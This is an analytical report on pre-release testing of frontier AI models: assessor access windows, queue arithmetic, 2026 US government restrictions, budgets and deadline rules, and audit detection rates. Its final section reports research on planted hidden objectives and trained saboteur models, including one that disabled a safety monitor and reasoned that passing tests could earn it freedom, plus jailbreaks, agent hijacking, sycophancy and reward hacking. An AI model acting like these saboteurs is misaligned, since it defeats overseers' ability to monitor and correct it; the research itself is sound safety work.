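In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table only partly supports this. AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. METR's time grew from 6–12 days for the o1 models to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio's time rose in 2026, from 8 days in April to 18 in the autumn. The very long periods for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole programmes of expert testing, so the gap between them and Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra is not evidence of a decline.

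Sometimes an auditor gets no time to test a model before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI got no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1. This was apparently the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Anthropic reportedly did give access to similar American organisations, so haste doesn't seem to be the explanation. The launch was also limited to approved partners.

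A week of testing may achieve less than it did in 2024, because some of the most important tests now take much longer to run. OpenAI's own experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An assessor with three days could complete only one 41-hour attempt like this, unless several ran in parallel.

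Testers need a fast connection to the model to run many tests at once, but those who spoke to Axios often had to share a connection that capped their usage. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, two of them with a high-throughput connection, and ran one simulated research task 30,000 times. Under a hypothetical cap of 1,000 runs a day, that experiment would have taken 30 days. Apollo still cited the short testing period, along with the model's frequent remarks about being tested, as a reason not to read much into the low rates of misbehaviour it found.

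The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that giving assessors at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems. Among assessment periods since 2024 with known dates, only GPT-5's was that long. It lasted four weeks, and METR actively worked for about three of them.

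### Which version the assessors had

Assessors who get access earlier have more time, but they test a less finished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which made its results more relevant to the released model, but it had only three days.

Checkpoints of the same model can differ a lot in capability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint on two simulated computer networks a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint broke through the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had broken through before, in 3 of 10. Testing only the older checkpoint would have understated what Mythos could do by May.

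SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra twice before OpenAI released it. It received the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening, although earlier models had refused all of them. On November 6 OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

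The versions with full production safeguards refused these requests throughout, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if someone got around the filters or if OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer. An outside team found the flaw, OpenAI fixed it, and the team checked the fix, all in under three weeks. Nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that the release was delayed.

### Releases that developers postponed themselves

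The longest safety delays on record came from developers' own decisions. In the clearest case, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It later released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 became available for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Most customers were therefore waiting more for better safeguards than for testing to finish.

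OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September release because it had triggered the company's safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which its rules require safeguards even for internal use. It encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored all use of the model with tools, and stopped any work that didn't comply until it did. Staff then used Astra under restrictions before it became more widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI hasn't published the original launch date, so a month is only a rough estimate of the delay.

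In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, for additional safety tests, and the company released it on August 5, about three weeks later than planned. The main worry was that someone could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks once its weights were public. Testing for that took more computing infrastructure than most assessors have, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the experiments, but it was probably much quicker than having each assessor repeat them.

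Companies also delay releases for reasons other than safety. Altman had already postponed gpt-oss once, in June 2025, because of an unexpected research result that he thought would be worth the wait. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first because it had run out of chips to serve everyone else. In June 2024 it postponed ChatGPT's advanced voice mode by a month for reasons that included teaching the model to refuse certain content and preparing the infrastructure for millions of users. An outsider can't tell how much of that month was for safety, and a company may prefer to give safety as its reason when the product isn't ready.

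In every case with a clear safety reason except gpt-oss, where testing itself took up some of the time, the developer had already learned something worrying and needed to build protections. A faster audit would not have shortened that work by much, though an earlier one might have let it start sooner. This list leaves out delays that governments ordered and the measures that Amodei announced in November.

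### Why the same audit can be quick or slow

An audit that takes three weeks of work can take three months to produce a result if the assessor is busy. For example, a single team might receive AI models at random times and spend three weeks on each audit on average, with some audits taking much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from submission to result is *S* × *A* ÷ (*A* − *S*), where *S* is the average length of an audit and *A* is the average gap between submissions. If an AI model arrives every six weeks on average, the result takes an average of 3 × 6 ÷ (6 − 3) = 6 weeks. If one arrives every four weeks, it takes 12 weeks.

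| Average gap between models | Share of time one team is busy | One team | One team, every audit exactly 3 weeks | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 25% | 4 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 3.0 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 50% | 6 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 75% | 12 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 3.5 weeks | 86% | 21 weeks | 12 weeks | 3.7 weeks |

The last three columns give the average time from submission to result. With one team, the queue keeps growing if the average gap is three weeks or less.

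If a new model arrives every four weeks instead of every six, the average delay doubles, even though each audit takes no longer. Adding a second team cuts that average from 12 weeks to about three and a half, because the two teams are rarely both busy when a new model arrives. Making audits more predictable also helps, but less. If both audits and arrivals ran to a fixed timetable, no developer would have to wait for a team, so developers have good reason to book assessors well before a launch.

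In practice, assessors don't usually let a queue build up to 12 weeks. They can turn down work, run several evaluations at once, or do less on each model. METR seems to have done some of this. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists evaluations of GPT-5 and of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Spending three weeks on each of these six developers in turn would have taken 18 weeks, but the report covers about 13. When assessors handle a heavy workload by doing less on each model, the result is weaker evidence rather than a later release.

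Models now come out even faster. OpenAI launched or updated models in its GPT-6 family six times between September 3 and November 17, 2026, according to its system cards and the list in its *Deployment safety*. That is about one every two weeks from one company, and a team that spends three weeks on each couldn't keep up. OpenAI doesn't treat them all as new systems. For example, it covered GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If a law required a full audit for every update, waiting for an audit to start could delay releases far more than the testing itself.

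### Staff and budgets

Keeping waits short is expensive because someone has to pay for teams that are often idle. In the example, a single team that gives results in six weeks is idle half the time. A non-profit that depends on one-off contracts would struggle to pay for that. OpenAI lists stable funding as one requirement for effective outside assessment.

Assessors publish little about their capacity, and the government figures are old. By 2025, AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year. Both bodies also do research and other work, so only part of this money was available for testing models before release.

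If developers release about 20 frontier models a year and each limited audit costs $300,000–600,000, as estimated earlier, auditing every model would cost $6–12 million a year. That would have taken most or all of the American budget in 2024, but would be a small expense for the developers if they shared it.

Auditors probably find it harder to get skilled people than money. It takes time to recruit a second team of virologists or hackers who can get the most out of a frontier model, and developers want to hire the same people. Higher fees alone might therefore do little to shorten a queue for audits in the first year.

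### Quick audits, or audits cut to fit

The short windows in the table may mean that audits don't take long and that complaints about delay are exaggerated. They may also mean that developers set the launch date first and give assessors whatever time is left, in which case the windows show only how long developers are willing to wait.

The GPT-6.2 Astra audit is the best evidence for the first reading. SecureBio found the most consequential problem within four days, and its final report was ready four days before launch. SecureBio had already tested several earlier OpenAI models with many of the same benchmarks. An assessor that has worked with the developer before and has already built its tests can evidently do useful work in three weeks, at least on biology and when the model isn't a large step up from the last one.

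Most of the other evidence supports the second reading. Anthropic said AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 without further experiments, and Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. Nobody has reported that Apollo asked Anthropic to wait, but the case shows that a developer can release a model without an assessor's conclusion. No outside assessor in the table is known to have delayed a release by needing more time.

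Some tests continue after launch. On December 1, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with its results on how the two models attack a hardened company network. This was almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI may well have seen the findings sooner, but a bank deciding whether to use either model in the first weeks after its release couldn't have read them.

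So the record can't show how much delay a thorough audit would cause, but the published dates allow a rough estimate. The next table assumes that developers gave the assessor each model on the actual date, but waited to release it until the assessor had had access for 20 weekdays.

| Model | Assessor | First access | Actual release | 20th weekday | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | September 3, 2024 | September 12 | September 30 | 18 days |
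| GPT-5 | METR | July 10, 2025 | August 7 | August 6 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | September 22, 2025 | September 29 | October 17 | 18 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | November 13, 2025 | November 24 | December 10 | 16 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | January 24, 2026 | February 5 | February 20 | 15 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | October 26, 2026 | November 17 | November 20 | 3 days |

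The estimate doesn't include public holidays, queues or the time needed to fix whatever the assessor finds. It is also based on 20 days of testing, which may not have been enough for Apollo's missing experiments on Opus 4.6. With those caveats, a proper testing window would have delayed these releases by about two and a half weeks at most. That is much shorter than the year-long reviews critics fear, but long enough to matter to a company whose rivals are about to launch. Developers could avoid most of the delay by giving the assessor a near-final model two or three weeks sooner, as long as the assessor then had a few days with the version intended for release.

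## What the US government's reviews of 2026 show

The US government restricted access to new AI models twice in June 2026, whereas no private assessor seems to have delayed a frontier model by asking for more time. The government first imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. Some critics cite these cases as proof that government review turns into licensing and delays releases by weeks. Others blame the delays on missing rules and too few experts, and think a published process would have been faster.

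### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall. The White House had removed his predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.

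Officials were also drafting an executive order. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On May 21 Trump refused to sign it. PBS News quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of" the American lead over China. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

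Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

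Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the partners get the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that, though some press reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer gives the government a finished model on September 1 and uses the full 30 days, partners get it on October 1. The public then gets it on October 13 if partners have it to themselves for 12 days, or on November 30 if they have it for 60. A developer would lose less time, or none, if it gave the government a near-final version while finishing other launch work.

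The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 40 days couldn't use it to sue. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and in the first four weeks the government restricted two companies' models without a framework in place.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

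Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was minor. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

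On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders can't compare its account with CAISI's, because that month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If Anthropic is right, 19 days without the model gave the public very little extra protection. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

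The withdrawal resembled a product recall more than a pre-deployment audit. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision. So a developer can cooperate with government testers and still have its model withdrawn days after launch.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 24 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

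OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. It began the limited preview on June 26 instead of the open launch it had planned, and the administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress. Everyone outside the approved group waited at least 12 extra days for access.

OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, which the Center for American Progress considers an implicit threat to every later release. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary even of pressing the White House for answers, in case it imposed export controls on them too, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

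### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary AI testing framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use to test models, or when companies would start using the framework (Sherri Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News.

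The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the documents and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stresses that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

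The government has good reasons to keep the hacking benchmark secret, since a developer who knew it could train a model to score below the threshold. It's harder to see why the government should hide how long a review lasts, who decides, or how a company becomes a trusted partner. A hospital that wants early access to a model for its security team can't tell whether it qualifies.

### How much of the delay was testing

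| Restriction | Start | End | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 unavailable to US organisations approved later | June 12 | June 26 | 14 days | Review of the Amazon report, negotiations |
| Fable 5 unavailable to everyone | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days | The same, plus a new classifier, which CAISI tested |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved customers | June 26 | July 8 | 12 days | Government approval of individual customers |

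Neither the government nor the companies have published how long the tests took. CAISI had about a week with each of two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If it took another week to test Fable's safeguards, 11 of the 18 days under export controls were not spent on testing. Anthropic needed some of those days to train the classifier, though it could have done that with Fable still on sale if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic says.

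Transformer attributes much of the rest to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed it to help reopen access, while another official pushed for terms closer to those favoured by the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI had only a minor role in this decision and in the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6. There is no public sign that officials were waiting for a test result on GPT-5.6.

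The waits for later models are mostly secret. OpenAI released six GPT-6 models and updates in the autumn, about two weeks apart. If each had needed a 30-day review that began only after the previous launch, the releases would have been spread over 150 days instead of 75. So the reviews must have been shorter or overlapped, or the government must have skipped some of the models, perhaps because they fell below its threshold or were minor updates.

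The length of the government's review is slightly easier to estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra than for other launches. SecureBio received the model 22 days before its release. If the government got the same version on the same day, its review took at most 22 days. The review could have taken longer if OpenAI gave officials an earlier version in September.

### Whether a published process would have been faster

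The evidence that review became licensing is strong. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, his administration forced two models off the market. It was soon approving another company's customers one by one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that one major problem was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

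There is less evidence that review itself takes weeks. Both delays lasted weeks, but most of that time seems to have gone into deciding what to do. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in late June that there was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". His worry was fair at the time, because Fable 5 was blocked and GPT-5.6 was restricted, but the government had cleared both by July 8.

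Saif Khan argues that officials hadn't hired the experts they needed because they had dismissed the risks, and that this left them with an opaque, "almost vibes-based" system. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include some leading AI companies, also wants a formal process in place of one-off decisions.

The Fable case suggests how better criteria could have saved time. As Anthropic points out, governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, is serious enough to act on. It proposes scoring each one on four questions:

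- How much ability does it give an attacker beyond what existing tools offer?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

If Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. With an agreed scale, officials could have run that comparison in a few days and might have let Fable stay on sale while Anthropic fixed the flaw. A jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks would have scored much higher, and a quick withdrawal would have been easier to defend.

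However, a published process can still be slow. A formal review that used the 90 days in the May draft would have delayed Fable almost five times as long as the improvised ban did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes outside checks on the NSA, which both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would act as assessors, and the government would publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The centres also wouldn't depend on money from the companies they assess.

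Criteria also save time only if officials follow them. Officials had CAISI's tests in June, but the tests had little effect on their decision. Better tests would probably have had little effect too, unless a law had required officials to justify the decision with evidence.

Releases came faster in the autumn, as one would expect if having a framework helped, even a secret one. Another possible explanation is that companies started giving officials their models earlier. In June Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Publishing the dates on which officials received each autumn model would help to separate these explanations and would hardly help an attacker.

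### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI has about $15 million this year, of which $5 million is half of a two-year loan. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Comparing the vulnerabilities listed may be a little unfair to CAISI, since some of its findings could be classified.

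As estimated earlier, limited audits of every frontier model would cost $6–12 million a year. That is 40–80% of CAISI's budget, which also has to pay for research and tests of foreign models. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the budget to $20 million, the most it can authorise under current House spending rules. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million.

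Fatima Khan, who reviewed OpenAI's plan for a federal law, thinks that even with $100 million CAISI would struggle to hire experts at salaries competitive with industry and set up classified computing facilities. Running the tests is comparatively cheap. She also questions whether a network of private assessors is necessary with only about five frontier developers, because government staff could start sooner and wouldn't depend on the companies for fees.

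But companies and other agencies could still ignore a CAISI with enough money, because no law obliges them to follow its advice. The White House can also easily change the center's leadership or stop it from publishing. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

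Closeness to political leaders can also help a testing body. Like CAISI, the British institute has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it seems to have more influence across government than CAISI does. But the White House could pressure CAISI's staff to change or withhold a finding without outsiders knowing. Letting CAISI publish its assessments again would make that harder. A law setting out its role, as the House bill proposes, would also protect it from a president who wanted to close it.

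### Deadlines and release by default

OpenAI's June plan, which is not a bill, is still the best-developed proposal for a fixed review period. It would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the legal deadline. The evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough capacity, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

To see the deadline's effect, suppose three companies each submit a model on the same day to one team, which evaluates one model at a time and needs 21 days for each. The companies release their models as soon as the rules allow.

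| Rule | Model A released | Model B released | Model C released | Evaluations finished before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline; each model waits for its evaluation | Day 21 | Day 42 | Day 63 | 3 |
| Release by default after 30 days | Day 21 | Day 30 | Day 30 | 1 |
| The same, with one 15-day extension | Day 21 | Day 42 | Day 45 | 2 |
| Release by default after 30 days, two teams | Day 21 | Day 21 | Day 30 | 2 |
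| Release by default after 30 days, three teams | Day 21 | Day 21 | Day 21 | 3 |

The deadline gets model C to users 33 days sooner, but without any evaluation. Adding the extension that Fatima Khan suggests allows one more evaluation to finish but delays two models by about two weeks. A second team also allows one more evaluation to finish, without delaying any model. The team could finish the other evaluations after release. This would still be useful for a model that the developer can update or withdraw, but much less useful for one whose weights anyone can download.

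A deadline with release by default also changes officials' incentives. Without one, waiting is safer for them, because they may be blamed if they clear a model that then causes harm, while delay hurts users, who mostly don't know what they are missing. If the deadline passes before officials finish testing, the model is released anyway, and they may have to explain why they weren't done. This gives them good reason to run the most important tests first and ask for more staff early, but also a reason to sign off on a superficial evaluation on day 29.

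For developers, the main benefit of a deadline is that they can plan a launch date. But a developer that expects an embarrassing finding might answer CAISI's questions slowly or submit its model when CAISI is busiest. If the evaluation never finishes, there may be no findings to publish. The law could pause the deadline while the developer owes CAISI information. But CAISI could then ask for one more document whenever it was running late, so the law would also have to limit the number of pauses.

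Release by default could also leave CAISI underfunded. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby Congress for a bigger CAISI if their models had to wait for it to finish, but they would lose little from a small one if they could release anyway. A government that disliked the reviews could then get rid of most of them by cutting CAISI's budget. Requiring developers to state clearly when they release a model without a finished evaluation would partly address this. A bank could decide to wait for the evaluation, so developers that sell to banks would want CAISI to have enough staff.

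OpenAI's deadline would probably not have prevented either delay in June, because it applies only to CAISI's evaluation, and other officials made those decisions. A law could also limit those officials' time. The Center for American Progress wants to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Senate draft would let a company challenge a decision to block its model in federal court, but Stan reports that negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. A lawsuit could easily take longer than 19 days unless the judge suspended the order at the start. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which also include federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks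 to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

Anthropic supports a stronger government power than OpenAI does. About two days before the export controls were applied to its models, it proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. A restriction under such a law could expire automatically unless officials produced evidence for renewing it. With a 14-day limit, Fable 5 could have returned on June 26, five days earlier than it did. If the flaw had been serious and still unfixed, officials would have had to show a judge or another independent body why the model should stay off the market.

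## What current tests can and cannot establish

Nobody can directly measure how many flaws an audit misses in a commercial model, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Anthropic's researchers have worked around this by planting flaws in models and testing whether auditors who don't know what the flaws are can find them. Three of these experiments, published between March 2025 and January 2026, give some idea of the detection rates that earlier calculations had to assume.

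### Audits of models with planted flaws

In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. They trained it on documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One invented error was giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors and never admit why. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

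Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After an open-ended search, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. On the best team, a single researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams, and a real flaw may not have a handful of documents that explain it. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, while an auditor checking a model before release doesn't know whether anything is. The result is still discouraging for outside assessors, because most of them had only ordinary users' access in January 2026, which is closer to what the failing team had than to what the other teams had.

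In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents that do this work. One agent attempted the same investigation as the four teams and solved it 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early theory. Running many copies at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this investigation while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review many suspicious transcripts to confirm them. A reader commenting on the post noted that the agents missed a model that wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the underlying problem. This behaviour seems more worrying than some they found, such as self-promotion.

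The third experiment was the closest to a real audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems and instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work. They then removed the instructions and trained new copies on the responses, producing three saboteurs, one trained on blatant sabotage and two on subtler examples. They added two benign models for comparison.

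An auditing agent then generated about 2,100 test conversations with the same settings as a real audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. In one conversation, a supposed engineer asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs, so the monitor would no longer have flagged anything.

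The agent's report identified only the blatant saboteur. The agent had flagged the worst conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If ten conversations out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. Bowman caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught both without him if the benign models had behaved as well as the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use.

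Most importantly, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide from an audit. They sometimes stated their aim outright or did damage that no honest mistake could explain. A model that made only small, plausible errors, or behaved well whenever it suspected a test, would have been much harder to catch. One saboteur refused an improper request, as a well-behaved model should, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and suggested that passing a possible test might earn it more freedom later. An assessor who couldn't see that reasoning would have counted the conversation in the model's favour.

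The samples are also tiny. The last column of this table gives 95% confidence intervals, assuming each team or planted flaw is an independent trial.

| Auditor | What it searched for | Result | Detection rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams of researchers | One hidden aim | 3 of 4 teams found it | 19–99% |
| AI agent, with a person reviewing transcripts | Ten planted behaviours | Found 7 | 35–93% |
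| Person with an AI agent, two hours | Three overt saboteurs | Found 3 | 29–100% |
| The same AI agent alone | Three overt saboteurs | Found 1 | 1–91% |

Catching three out of three planted saboteurs is consistent with a true detection rate of about 30%, well below the 55% that sound systems needed to find buyers in the lemons example. An audit would have to catch all 29 of 29 planted saboteurs to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate was at least 90%. AI agents make an experiment of that size practical because each new copy starts without knowing the answer, whereas a person can investigate a given model only once.

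Britain's AISI has looked for the same danger in ordinary models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage by any of the models, which included GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some conversations, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

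The researchers accept that they could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught. The grader was also hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to learn from. Running the same scenarios on Anthropic's three saboteur models would help to fix the grader and show how much reassurance a clean result provides.

### Faults in real systems

Testers have found serious faults in commercial systems too. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer for a customer, 16 researchers with biosafety-related doctorates tried to attack it 110 times. Sixteen attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch, VentureBeat reports. Red teams also found seven universal exploits. AISI took part and had access to the system's internal reasoning.

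CAISI found a way to break into ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks an AI agent. The attack worked about half the time, and CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI may have been testing the released product by then, in which case the product launched with the vulnerabilities and the fix protected customers only after launch.

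AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across questions. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Outside testing probably contributed. Anthropic, for example, gave both CAISI and AISI access to its systems at several stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But developers were also improving their safeguards themselves, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

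These cases, like the flaw SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, show that outside testers find flaws worth fixing and that a fix can take days or less. They can't show how many flaws remain. Two teams that test the same system separately could roughly estimate that number. Suppose one team finds 10 serious flaws and the other finds 8, including 4 that the first team also found. The first team has then found half of the second team's flaws. If the teams search independently, it has probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 20. Together the teams know of 14, which leaves about 6. In practice, both teams would probably try the obvious attacks first, so the true number is likely to be higher. CAISI and AISI could make this comparison for the models they both test.

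The best-known failure of pre-release testing is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Another month of the same tests would probably not have caught the problem, but testing for sycophancy or giving more weight to the testers' impressions might have.

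OpenAI has since tried a method that doesn't require anyone to guess the fault in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how common each would be after release. When they applied the method to GPT-5.1 in retrospect, they found a problem that OpenAI could have caught before release. The model had a new way to earn rewards in training without doing the intended work, called "calculator hacking".

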